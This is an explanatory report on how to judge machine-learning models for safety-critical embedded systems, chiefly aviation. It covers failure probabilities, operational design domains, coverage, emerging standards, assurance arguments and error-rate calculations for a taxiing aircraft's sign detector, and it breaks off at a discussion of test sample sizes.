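# Quality criteria for machine-learning models in embedded critical systems: accuracy, robustness, coverage and explainability

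## Learned components in critical embedded systems

An embedded system is a computer that does a fixed job inside a larger machine, such as running a car's anti-lock brakes or an airliner's flight controls. Engineers call it critical when its failure can kill or seriously injure people. Most such computers run programs that people wrote line by line, but manufacturers of aircraft, cars, spacecraft and industrial plant now also want to install machine-learning models. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable parameters, often millions of them, and a training algorithm sets those parameters from examples.

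In critical systems training normally stops before the machine enters service, and the parameters then stay fixed. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), a guide for European space projects, uses the term offline learning for this. A model that goes on learning in operation is much harder to approve. As Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) argues, its owner would have to show that every change the model could undergo is safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases. (Adelard is a British safety consultancy and did the work for the UK's nuclear regulator.)

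### Three classes of model

A classifier outputs a category. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes one that detects no-entry signs for a taxiing aircraft. A camera on the aircraft films the way ahead, a neural network labels each image as containing a sign or not, and the braking system warns the crew if they are about to enter a restricted area. Object detectors like this one also output a box around the object, but safety depends mostly on whether they report the sign at all.

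A regressor outputs a number, such as a distance or the remaining life of a part, and both the size and the direction of its errors matter. Suppose one estimates the same aircraft's braking distance. In Pai's example, the top taxi speed is 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the maximum deceleration is 6 metres per second squared. The aircraft rolls 46 metres before the pilot acts and 20 metres more under braking. The total of 66 metres is within the 85 metres from which the detector has to work. On a slippery surface that halves the deceleration, the braking distance doubles to 40 metres and the total rises to 86, slightly over the limit. A regressor that still outputs 20 metres there underestimates the braking distance by 20 metres, which is dangerous. If it output 60 metres on a dry surface, the error would be twice as large, but the overestimate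 would lead to an early warning.

A neural controller is a network whose outputs change the inputs it receives next. Collision avoidance is the standard aviation example. ACAS X gives pilots steering advice when another aircraft comes too close, based on a large body of precalculated data. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that these data are hard to store on certified avionics hardware, so engineers have trained neural networks to reproduce them in less memory. The compression is lossy, so some of the network's advice can differ from the original. If the pilot follows the advice, this changes where the two aircraft are a moment later, and their new positions are the network's next input. Engineers call the controller, the machine it steers and the surroundings, taken together over time,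 a closed loop.

### Model, component and system

The network is only a small part of what is installed on the aircraft. Pai distinguishes the model, the learned component and the system. The model is the trained function. The learned component is the model together with everything needed to run it: the software that prepares the camera images, the software that interprets the network's outputs, and the hardware. The system is the whole emergency braking function, including its controller and its link to the cockpit warnings.

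ECSS distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which developers obtain by converting the trained model for the target computer. A test on a workstation is evidence about the trained model, but the conversion may have introduced changes in the inference model. A component can also be faulty even if its model is good, for instance if the preparation software scales images differently than the developers did for training.

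Regulators set the maximum probability of failure for each level of severity. The manufacturer determines how each function's failure would affect the aircraft and its occupants, classifies the failure by severity and seeks the regulator's agreement. Safety engineers then divide the permitted probability among the parts of the system, and the learned component as a whole gets one share. Its developers must turn that share into a requirement on the model. In Pai's example, the component may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations, but the model may miss the sign in up to one image in ten, because the component pools twelve images and needs only six detections to confirm a sign. The model's 90% therefore can't be compared directly with the 99.98% required of the component.

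### Safety objectives and development assurance levels

A safety objective is the highest acceptable probability of a harmful event, per hour, per flight or per demand. In civil aviation, it falls by a factor of a hundred with each step up in severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes the scale for large transport aircraft in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). For smaller aircraft, the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) also pairs each severity with a development assurance level, a letter indicating how rigorous the development process must be. The table gives the levels for the primary systems of commuter aircraft, which have the same probability limits as large transports.

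| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most about | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
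| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

One in a billion per flight hour means one event in roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying. The FAA averages this rate over the whole operating lives of all aircraft of a type. It requires both numerical proof for catastrophic failures and a design in which no single failure, however improbable, can lead to catastrophe. Minor failures need no numerical proof. A designer using a neural network in a function whose failure could be catastrophic therefore needs some independent protection beside it.

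For light aircraft, the limits are based on historical accident rates. The FAA started from the rate of fatal accidents in poor visibility for small single-engined aircraft, about 1 per 10,000 flight hours. About a tenth of these accidents came from failures of the aircraft's own systems, which gives 1 per 100,000 hours. The FAA assumed ten possible catastrophic failures per aircraft and divided this rate equally among them, so the limit for each is 1 per million hours. This is a thousand times looser than the limit for commuter aircraft, and the required assurance level is C rather than A.

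An objective applies to a function in a particular use. Pai's sign detector only has to meet the limits for minor failures because the pilot is also looking out for the signs and the alert is a backup. The same network with the same parameters would have to meet stricter limits in an aircraft that relied on it to stop.

Until now, failure probabilities have applied to hardware and assurance levels to software. Pai expects regulators to demand both for learned components, which raises the question of what a probability of failure could mean for software.

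### How a deterministic model can have a failure probability

A failure rate per hour describes hardware failures from wear and corrosion well enough, but software does not degrade in this way. A frozen network is deterministic, so its output for each possible input is either always right or always wrong. If it misses the sign in an image once, it will miss it every time it processes that image.

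Chance enters through which inputs occur. Write *p(x)* for the probability that the input *x* turns up in operation, and let *e(x)* be 1 if the model's output for *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right. Pai defines the probability of failure as

**P(failure) = Σ e(x) · p(x)**, summed over every possible input *x*.

A model's failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong, or an integral if the inputs are continuous. For example, suppose a detector has only three possible inputs: a sign in clear daylight (90% of cases), a sign in rain (7%), and a sign with the low sun behind it (3%). If the detector is always right on the first two and always wrong on the third, its failure probability is 0.03. If the aircraft then moves to a northern airport in winter, where low sun accounts for 12% of cases, the same model's failure probability rises to 0.12.

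The number therefore depends on both the model and its operating conditions. For a classifier with two possible outputs, it is the generalisation error, which is the expected error on inputs drawn as they occur in operation, including inputs that were not in the training data. Developers cannot calculate it exactly because they do not have a complete list of the inputs, their probabilities and the correct outputs. They estimate it from samples, and the estimate is only as good as the match between the sampled inputs and those that occur in operation.

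Pai concedes that putting such a figure in a fault tree, the diagram safety engineers use to combine the failures of parts, departs from the convention of including only hardware failures. Adelard reaches a similar conclusion on more pragmatic grounds. It accepts that a learned component's failures are systematic in principle, but considers it more practical to treat them as random because engineers cannot characterise the inputs that cause them. Pai's argument seems stronger because it holds for any frozen model once the input probabilities are given, however much engineers know about the model's faults. It also shows exactly what must stay constant for the figure to keep its meaning.

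The formula gives a probability per input, but safety objectives are per hour or per flight. At ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, a failure probability of one in a million per image would produce an error about every 28 hours if the images were independent. But successive images are nearly alike. If low sun makes the detector fail, it may fail on 600 images in a row and then not again for months, and an average over images doesn't show this pattern. Pai derived the component's requirements from a simpler model in which images are independent, but he accepts that they are not, and therefore requires developers to verify the component on data that keep this dependence.

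For a regressor, someone must first decide how large an error counts as wrong, perhaps with a tighter tolerance in the dangerous direction. A neural controller is harder still, because *p(x)* depends on the controller as well as the outside world. The controller's outputs help determine which inputs come next, so a retrained controller will receive a different mixture of inputs.

### Why conventional software assurance does not carry over

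The usual case for trusting critical software rests on how it was developed. Engineers write requirements, refine them into a design and then into code, trace each piece of code to the requirement it serves, and test the code. At the highest criticality level, the tests must meet a demanding coverage criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The FAA relies on this process because exhaustive testing works only for simple systems. Complex systems have too many states to test, so some of the confidence in them has to come from a rigorous development process.

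Like conventional software, a learned component has too many states to test exhaustively, but it lacks the development process that compensates for this. Adelard traces the problem to the requirements. People can write "detect no-entry signs", but they cannot specify the right output for every possible array of pixels, and if they could, they would probably not need machine learning. The training data therefore become the actual specification, which may differ from what the designer intended. Requirements also cannot be traced to the implementation, because no group of parameters corresponds to a requirement in the way a block of code does. When a tester finds an error, the developers have no faulty line to correct, so they change the data or the training method and retrain. Retraining can change the output on any other input, so all the testing has to be repeated.

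Testers also learn little from exercising the code, because the program that runs a neural network consists largely of multiplications and additions, and a single image may execute nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters. Testers cannot safely assume that an input between two passed tests would pass too, because a small change in the input can change the output abruptly.

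Some established practices still apply, since the software around the model is ordinary software. Adelard expects static analysis (checking a program without running it) to remain useful for proving that the inference code will not crash, and considers strict version control of data and models more important than before. But ECSS acknowledges that Europe's software-quality requirements for space suit deterministic control algorithms, not learning systems, and its handbook excludes the highest criticality category.

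Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose using the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Developers would then decide what the test data must contain before collecting them, instead of following the common practice of gathering whatever is available and splitting it in two. Reviewers could examine and dispute these specifications. However, the test data would still specify the model's behaviour only at the points they contain, and properties such as robustness need separate checks, as Kuwajima and colleagues say. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a broader version of this approach, called learning assurance, which covers the whole process from data collection to the installed model.

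### The operational design domain

All of this depends on specifying the conditions in which the component is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). In a paper on its approach to AI, EASA says the evidence has to show that the component functions safely and reliably within the declared domain, and that this evidence does not support conclusions about conditions outside it.

Industries use the term ODD at different levels. Werner and colleagues point out that in the car industry the ODD describes the conditions for the whole vehicle. EASA calls that the operational domain and reserves ODD for the learned component, where the description has to be more detailed. For the sign detector, the system-level description might be "taxiing by day or night at up to 30 knots". The component's ODD would have to add details such as the height of the sun, the sign's size in pixels and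 the amount of dirt on the lens.

A specification must state how often each operating condition occurs, as well as the permitted ranges, because the failure probability depends on those frequencies. Kuwajima and colleagues give an invented specification for a car's camera: 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. The model must classify 90% of pedestrians correctly by day and 85% by night. If pedestrians appear in those proportions, a model that exactly meets the specification misclassifies 12% of them overall. In a fleet that drives only at night, it misclassifies 15%, even though every trip stays within the permitted ranges.

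Pai also argues that the operational design domain (ODD) should include abnormal and borderline inputs, because a model's failure on them usually reveals a gap in the description of its operating conditions. Including them is sensible, but it makes the ODD harder to write because there are few data for estimating how often rare conditions occur.

### Four meanings of coverage

"Coverage" is a common word in this field, and authors use it for four unrelated quantities.

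- **Structural coverage** is the share of a program's or network's internal elements that a set of tests exercises, for example the share of neurons that become active at least once.
- **Domain coverage** is the share of the conditions in the ODD that a set of data or tests represents. Kuwajima and colleagues propose measuring test data against a published catalogue of 1,469 hazards for computer vision.
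- **Statistical coverage** is how often a stated interval, or a stated set of answers, contains the true value. If the braking estimator outputs "18 to 22 metres" and similar ranges, and 95 in 100 of these contain the true distance, its statistical coverage is 95%.
- **Acceptance rate** is the share of inputs on which a model gives an answer instead of abstaining. Some papers call this coverage too. A sign detector that declines to judge 3 images in 100 has an acceptance rate of 97%.

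High coverage in one sense does not imply high coverage in the others. Ten thousand daylight images might activate almost every neuron in the detector and still include no night scenes. The braking estimator could reach perfect statistical coverage by always answering "between 0 and 1,000 metres". A model that never abstains has an acceptance rate of 100%, even if all its answers are wrong.

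## Which quality attributes are demanded, and for which class of model

Standards bodies, regulators and research institutes have published several lists of the quality attributes a learned component should have. The lists overlap a good deal, and most include reliability and robustness. Very few give figures that a component must reach, so developers have to derive them from the system's safety objectives.

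### The main lists

ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) is the international quality standard for AI systems. It adapts ISO/IEC 25010, the general standard for software quality, by adding attributes such as robustness, transparency and the operator's ability to intervene. It defines these attributes but sets no thresholds for them.

In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues criticise ISO/IEC 25059 for mixing attributes of the whole system with attributes of the learned component. Their example is co-existence, a product's ability to share an environment and its resources with other products without harming them. A team that builds only the model cannot test co-existence, but the system's designers can turn it into limits on the model's running time and memory.

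Most of these researchers work at the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They collected 163 attributes from three ISO standards and two earlier studies, wrote each on a card and sorted the cards into groups. They kept only the attributes that a tester can check on the component alone. Their final list has 30 attributes in seven groups, again with definitions but no thresholds. "Health and safety risk consideration" is on the list, with the same status as reusability. Equal status is reasonable for software in general, but in a critical system the other attributes matter mainly because they affect safety.

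Two other ISO documents start from safety. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) concerns functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. It classifies AI technologies by how far engineers can apply existing safety standards to them, and separately by the role the AI plays. As a technical report, it offers guidance but imposes no requirements. Under ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers road vehicles, manufacturers derive safety requirements for the AI from the vehicle's hazards, decide which properties matter for those requirements (robustness and generalisation are typical), set their own target values, and argue that the result is safe enough.

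ECSS lists five characteristics for space projects: functionality, reliability, robustness, resilience and explainability. It divides robustness into local robustness, which means that similar inputs get equivalent outputs, and global robustness, which means that the component still does its job on abnormal or unknown inputs. Resilience is the ability to keep operating after a fault. One suggested test for space hardware is to flip individual bits in the model's parameters, as radiation can do in orbit.

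ECSS also gives a number. As a rule of thumb for classifiers, it recommends seeking an F1 score above 0.9 and discarding models below 0.8, though it adds that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's detections that are real) with recall (the share of real objects that it detects):

**F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)**

Here TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Suppose two sign detectors process the same images, which contain 100 no-entry signs. The first misses 18 signs and raises no false alarms, so its F1 is 164/182, or 0.90. The second finds all 100 signs but raises 52 false alarms, so its F1 is 200/252, or 0.79. By the rule of thumb, the first is very good and the second should be rejected. But the first misses 18% of signs, and Pai's requirement for the taxiing aircraft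 allows at most 10%. The second meets that requirement, and whether its false alarms are tolerable depends on how often they would distract the crew.

EASA's lists are broader because they include the people around the component. Issue 02 of its concept paper divides the guidance into four parts: an analysis of the application's trustworthiness, AI assurance, human factors, and the mitigation of remaining safety risks. The developer's obligations vary with the risk. EASA's formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, turns this approach into draft specifications. It responds to the section of the EU AI Act on high-risk systems, which requires "appropriate" accuracy and robustness without putting figures on either. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the assurance requirements will depend on the AI system's authority and its effect on safety.

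### Status of the aviation documents

None of the new aviation documents was final in early autumn 2026. EASA published NPA 2025-07 in November 2025 and accepted public comments until March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. A second proposal will connect the general specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that it was planned for 2026.

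Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper is also still a proposal. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August and then has to consolidate the text. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error, and systems that may operate with no person present.

The main industry standard is ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983. A joint committee of SAE, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, has worked on it since 2019, and the publication date has slipped repeatedly. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026, while the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the target to the third quarter of 2026. In October 2026, the committee's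 EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, that is, from examples with known correct answers. It will also go no higher than development assurance level C. In an airliner, this limit excludes every function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, but that is not the case in many light aircraft.

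The scope also depends on how a neural controller was trained. The first issue covers supervised learning, so it could apply to a collision-avoidance network trained to reproduce precalculated advice, if the required assurance level is low enough. It excludes controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which the committee plans to address in a later issue.

### What practitioners consider important

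Lewis and colleagues also surveyed practitioners about their list. They invited people from organisations including a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial company, and received 22 complete responses in August and September 2025. Just over half of the respondents either did not know what a quality attribute was or had only read about the concept.

The first question was open-ended: which properties do you test, or should you test? Accuracy and closely related measures made up about 19% of the 128 answers, far more than any other property. Latency and bias made up about 6% each. The respondents then rated all 30 attributes on five-point scales for importance and difficulty of testing. They rated reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness as the most important, and domain adaptability, portability, replaceability,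 reusability and explainability as the least.

The survey is weak evidence about critical systems. It had only 22 respondents, so each person is 4.5% of the sample and small differences in rank mean little. The questions covered machine learning in general, including large language models. Respondents also disagreed about whether health and safety risks are important to test, which would be surprising among engineers who build flight controls. The survey does show fairly clearly that accuracy dominates when people name attributes unprompted, and that they endorse many others once they see a list.

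The survey's low rating for explainability and the regulators' insistence on it mostly concern different questions. Lewis and colleagues asked how important it is to *test* an attribute on the component, while regulators want to know whether particular people will have the information they need. EASA's guidance separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from those that the crew needs during operation, and it treats the crew's needs as a matter of human factors. Testing the network alone can't show whether a pilot understands a warning, because that also depends on the display, the procedures and the pilot's training.

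Some of the disagreement is also about names. Lewis and colleagues define testability partly as making failures visible, and have a separate attribute, analysability, for diagnosing their causes. Engineers want explanations for much the same purposes, and the respondents put testability in the top five.

However, the respondents placed explainability and the related attribute interpretability among the five hardest to test. A regulator can therefore require explanations that the developer has no agreed way of checking. ECSS, which is more flexible, advises developers to prefer explainable models where possible but accepts that some applications gain nothing from them, and that performance can then come first.

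### Attributes and metrics by class of model

The same attribute needs a different metric for each class of model. The table gives common choices.

| Attribute | Classifier | Regressor | Neural controller | What these metrics leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Miss rate, false-alarm rate, F1 | Average error; share of errors beyond a tolerance | Share of simulated runs that end safely | How much harm each error causes |
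| Reliability | Failures to detect per operation | Dangerous errors per operation | Unsafe events per operating hour | Conditions too rare to appear in the tests |
| Robustness | Share of labels that stay correct under a set disturbance | Largest change in output under a set disturbance | Share of runs that stay safe with disturbed sensors or surroundings | Disturbances that nobody thought to include |
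| Stated uncertainty | Whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time | Share of intervals that contain the true value | Gap between the predicted and actual results of an action | Whether the figures hold in each condition as well as on average |
| Explainability | Image regions that most affected the label | Contribution of each input to the number | Inputs that most affected the chosen action | Whether the explanation is true to the model and useful to its reader |
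| Execution time | Longest measured time per image | Longest measured time per estimate | Longest measured delay from sensor to action | Slower cases that the tests did not trigger |
| Memory | Peak use on the target computer | Peak use on the target computer | Peak use on the target computer | Demand from other programs on the same computer |
| Numerical precision | Share of labels that change after conversion | Largest change in output after conversion | Difference between the paths steered before and after conversion | Inputs outside the comparison set |

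Lists of component attributes suit classifiers and regressors better than controllers. The 30 attributes from Lewis and colleagues do not include closed-loop stability. Their method would have excluded it, because a tester cannot check it without the machine that the network controls. ECSS does include the closed loop, and treats its robustness to disturbances as a separate verification problem.

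Execution time, memory and numerical precision matter more on embedded hardware than on a workstation. A detector that labels every image correctly can still fail if it is too slow. In Pai's example, the aircraft needs 66 of the available 85 metres to stop on a dry surface, and at 30 knots it covers the remaining 19 metres in about 1.2 seconds. Suppose the component waits for all twelve images before it warns the crew. At 0.1 seconds per image, the warning comes after 1.2 seconds and the aircraft can barely stop in time. At 0.15 seconds per image, the warning comes after 1.8 seconds and the aircraft overshoots by almost 9 metres.

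Developers often save memory by storing parameters at lower precision, which is called quantisation. A network with ten million parameters takes up 40 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter and 10 megabytes at 8 bits. The rounding can change some outputs, so ECSS recommends evaluating and testing the converted model again. Developers must also measure execution time and power consumption on the target hardware, because both differ on a workstation.

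### Assurance arguments

Instead of working through a checklist of attributes, a developer can write an assurance argument. This starts with a claim about safety, breaks it down into smaller claims, and supports each of them with evidence. The best-known method for learned components is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published the guidance in 2021. It has six stages:

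1. **Scoping.** The developers describe the system, its surroundings and the component's role, and record the safety requirements that the component has to meet.
2. **Safety requirements.** They translate these into requirements on the model's performance and robustness.
3. **Data management.** They specify what the data must contain and show that the collected data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough.
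4. **Model learning.** They train and select a model, and record the reasons for their choices.
5. **Verification.** They check the model against its requirements with data that played no part in training, and sometimes with mathematical proof.
6. **Deployment.** They show that the model still meets its requirements once it is part of the system, and that the system can cope with its errors.

Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if they find problems at a later one.

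Suppose the sign detector's developers verify its model on 5,000 images of no-entry signs and it detects 4,600, or 92%. The requirement is 90%, so the model passes on a checklist. In an assurance argument, the 92% has to support the claim that the component fails to confirm a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. For that, the developers must assume that the detection rate is about the same in all conditions.

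Suppose that 150 of the images show a low sun, and that the model detects the sign in only 90 of these, or 60%. It detects 93% of the rest, so the overall figure remains 92%. The component needs six detections in twelve images. At a detection rate of 60%, it gets fewer than six about 16% of the time, even if errors on successive images are independent. If the sun is low in 3% of taxi operations, the component fails in about 47 of every 10,000 operations for this reason alone, which is more than twenty times the limit.

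The 92% is correct but does not support the claim. The developers could collect more images with a low sun and retrain the model, add a second sensor, or exclude low sun from the ODD and make sure the crew knows. Whichever they choose, they have to revise the argument and provide new evidence.

### Fixed criteria or arguments

Supporters of fixed criteria can reply that a better checklist would have caught the problem. ECSS already recommends testing a model separately on difficult parts of the ODD, and a regulator could require at least 90% on each part. Fixed criteria also let a regulator compare two products directly, and two auditors with the same results should reach the same verdict. Newcomers would find fixed criteria easier too. EUROCAE reports that drone makers and small companies find the objectives of the existing aviation software standard abstract and have trouble turning them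 into engineering tasks. They would need still more judgement to make an open-ended argument.

The objection to fixed criteria is that no single threshold suits every use, as the sign detector's dependence on an attentive pilot shows. Developers may also aim for the listed number and neglect hazards it does not capture. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* similarly says that engineers have to establish a model's limits as well as its accuracy, for example in rare weather or with incomplete sensor data. EASA advises against treating the themes of its framework as separate checklists.

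Arguments have a different weakness. The company seeking approval usually writes them, and it has good reason to look for evidence that supports its claims but little reason to look for evidence against them. The RAF's Nimrod aircraft, for example, had a safety case, which is an assurance argument for a whole system. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise, undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the safety case had missed serious design flaws.

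The case for standardising measurement methods seems strong, since comparisons and audits depend on them, but it is much weaker for thresholds, because an acceptable error rate depends on what happens when the model is wrong. The draft of ED-324 partly follows this division. Its objectives apply to all projects and become stricter as the effect on safety grows, while engineers set the performance requirements for each system.

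However, SAE International and EUROCAE still treat a deployed model as ordinary software, which is qualified if correct and not qualified otherwise, and they attribute random failures only to hardware. Pai assigns a failure probability to the model itself. The two views differ less in practice, because their committee also equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds and an accepted level of error. A "correct" model in this sense can still be wrong on some inputs, and its developers have to show that those errors are rare enough for the function it performs.

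## Accuracy and error rates as evidence of safety

To show that a model's errors are rare enough, developers have to count them, and the error rate depends on what they divide that count by. A classifier that reports whether a hazard is present has four possible outcomes.

| | Hazard present | No hazard present |
|---|---|---|
| **Model reports a hazard** | True positive (TP), a hit | False positive (FP), a false alarm |
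| **Model reports nothing** | False negative (FN), a miss | True negative (TN) |

The usual metrics are ratios of these counts:

- **Accuracy** = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all images that the model gets right.
- **Precision** = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its reports that are real hazards.
- **Recall** = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real hazards that it reports.
- **False negative rate**, or miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), the share of real hazards that it misses. This is always 1 minus the recall.

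Accuracy is a misleading measure of safety when hazards are rare. Suppose a hazard appears in 1 frame in 1,000. A detector that never reports anything is 99.9% accurate, while one that finds 95% of the hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of the remaining frames is only about 99.0% accurate.

| | Never fires | Finds 95% of hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0 | 950 |
| Misses | 1,000 | 50 |
| False alarms | 0 | 9,990 |
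| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Recall | 0% | 95% |
| Precision | Undefined | 8.7% |

The useless detector has the higher accuracy, because 999 of every 1,000 frames contain no hazard and it is right on all of them.

Precision depends on how common hazards are. The second detector's precision would be 99% on a test set with equal numbers of frames with and without a hazard, but in operation it is 8.7%, so about eleven of every twelve alarms are false. Recall is 95% in both cases because it is calculated only from frames with a hazard, but it could differ if the hazards in operation are harder or easier to detect than those in the test set. False alarms do not affect recall, so a detector that reports a hazard in every frame has a recall of 100%.

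### Weighting errors by their harm

Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Developers can instead give each type of error a weight for the harm it does, and compare detectors by the total:

**Expected harm = (number of misses × harm per miss) + (number of false alarms × harm per false alarm)**

If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as *w*, the detector that never fires in the example above scores 1,000*w* and the other scores 50*w* + 9,990. With equal weights (*w* = 1), the first has the lower, and therefore better, score, so the ranking is the same as for accuracy. The second is better if a miss is more than about 10.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

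Choosing the weights is the hard part. A false alarm briefly distracts a pilot if the detector only issues alerts, but it can kill someone if the detector applies the brakes itself. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency braking system, treats missed pedestrians and "ghost braking" (emergency braking when there is nobody to avoid) as two separate hazards. It rates the severity of ghost braking as high because it can be fatal, and notes that the driver would have no chance to counteract it. At ten frames per second, a million frames last about 28 hours, so the second detector would raise nearly 10,000 false alarms in that much driving. This rules it out as a trigger for automatic brakes, however many pedestrians it finds.

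A single weighted total also lets a developer offset extra missed pedestrians with fewer ghost brakings. Separate limits for each hazard prevent this and fit the way safety engineers already work. Weights are still useful for choosing between detectors that meet both limits.

Pai makes this separation in his fault tree for the taxiing aircraft. He adapted the braking system from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev and colleagues, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. Pai points out that an alert can also be missing when all the equipment is working, because the model failed to detect the sign. He therefore divides malfunctions into false alerts and missing alerts, but he derives requirements only for the missing ones. He concedes that leaving out false positives on individual images makes his requirements too optimistic.

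The harm of a miss also depends on whether the detector finds the sign in later images. It usually receives another image of the sign a moment later, so the harm comes from missing the sign in every image. Pai's derivation starts from this observation.

### From missed signs to missed images

The failure is minor, so the whole alerting function may fail at most once in 1,000 flight hours. The case study's fault tree allowed 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights. This was halved to an objective of at most 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations, because the case study assumed an average of two signs per flight.

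The component looks at twelve images of each sign and confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the model misses seven or more images. Pai assumes that the model misses each image with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The number of missed images then follows the binomial distribution:

**P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*^*i* · (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*)**, summed from *i* = 7 to *i* = 12.

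C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the twelve images the model misses. For *p* = 0.1 and *i* = 7, there are 792 ways, and the term is 792 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^5, or about 0.000047. The other five terms add about 0.000003. The component therefore misses about 1 sign in 20,000, a quarter of the objective's limit.

The component reaches the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 when the miss rate *p* is about 0.124. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, which leaves some margin. The margin matters because the number of missed signs rises steeply with *p*. At a miss rate of 0.2, the component would miss about 1 sign in 256, 78 times as many as at 0.1.

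A recall of 0.9 can be enough if the component votes over several images, but the model would need a recall of 0.9998 if the component had to decide from a single image.

The tolerable miss rate also depends on the voting threshold. If the component needed seven detections, the formula would give a rate of about 0.083, and if it needed five, about 0.17. Pai, who solves the equation graphically, gives 0.087 and 0.177. A lower threshold makes the miss-rate requirement easier to meet but also makes false confirmations more likely. If the model wrongly detected a sign in 10% of images that contain none, again independently, lowering the threshold from six to five would make the component confirm a nonexistent sign eight times as often. Pai's requirements do not limit false confirmations because they cover only misses.

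Another of his requirements is hard to interpret. He limits the share of missed images in each sequence of twelve to 0.187, which he obtains by adding one standard deviation to the average number of misses. Three misses in a sequence (0.25) exceed this limit. A model with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 and independent errors would miss three or more images in about 11% of sequences, even though it comfortably meets the safety objective. The figure makes more sense as a warning level than as a limit on every sequence.

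### When errors on successive images are correlated

The binomial formula holds only if missing one image does not make missing the next more likely. Successive video frames do not meet this condition. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Pai.

Suppose 1% of signs are hard to see, perhaps because of dirt or low sun, and the model misses 70% of the images of these signs. If its average miss rate is still 0.1, it misses 9.4% of the images of all other signs. Assume that errors are independent for any given sign. The component then misses a hard sign 88% of the time and any other sign about once in 30,000:

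**0.01 × 0.88 + 0.99 × 0.00003 ≈ 0.009**

The component misses about 0.9% of all signs, some 44 times the objective, even though the model's recall is exactly the required 0.9.

A developer who looked for correlation between errors could easily dismiss it, because the coefficient in this example is only 0.04. The model misses both of any two images of a sign 1.36% of the time, compared with 1% if its errors were fully independent. But it takes seven misses for the component to fail, and nearly all such failures involve the small group of hard signs. As a result, the component misses signs about 176 times as often as the formula predicts.

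A recall of 0.9 means an average of 1.2 misses per twelve images. If every sign had one or two misses, the component would never miss a sign. If the misses were concentrated so that every affected sign had exactly seven, it would miss 17% of signs. Recall on images alone is compatible with any rate of missed signs from 0 to 17%.

Engineers had already met this problem in conventional software, where several programs written by separate teams vote on the output. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. This dependence is stronger when difficulty varies more between inputs. There is even less reason to expect independent failures from a single network that processes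 twelve similar images.

Pai replies that he uses the binomial model only to specify the requirements, which developers must then verify on correlated images. He also argues that random errors lie between the best case, in which the model is always right, and the worst, in which it is consistently wrong. He concludes from this that a component verified against all the requirements will meet the objective.

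This reply works only because the limit on missed signs is one of the requirements. As the example shows, a model can meet every requirement on its average miss rate per image and still exceed that limit. The limit therefore needs its own test that counts whole encounters rather than images.

### How many samples a test needs

A miss rate measured on test data is only an estimate of the rate in operation. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

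**P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2*n*ε²)**

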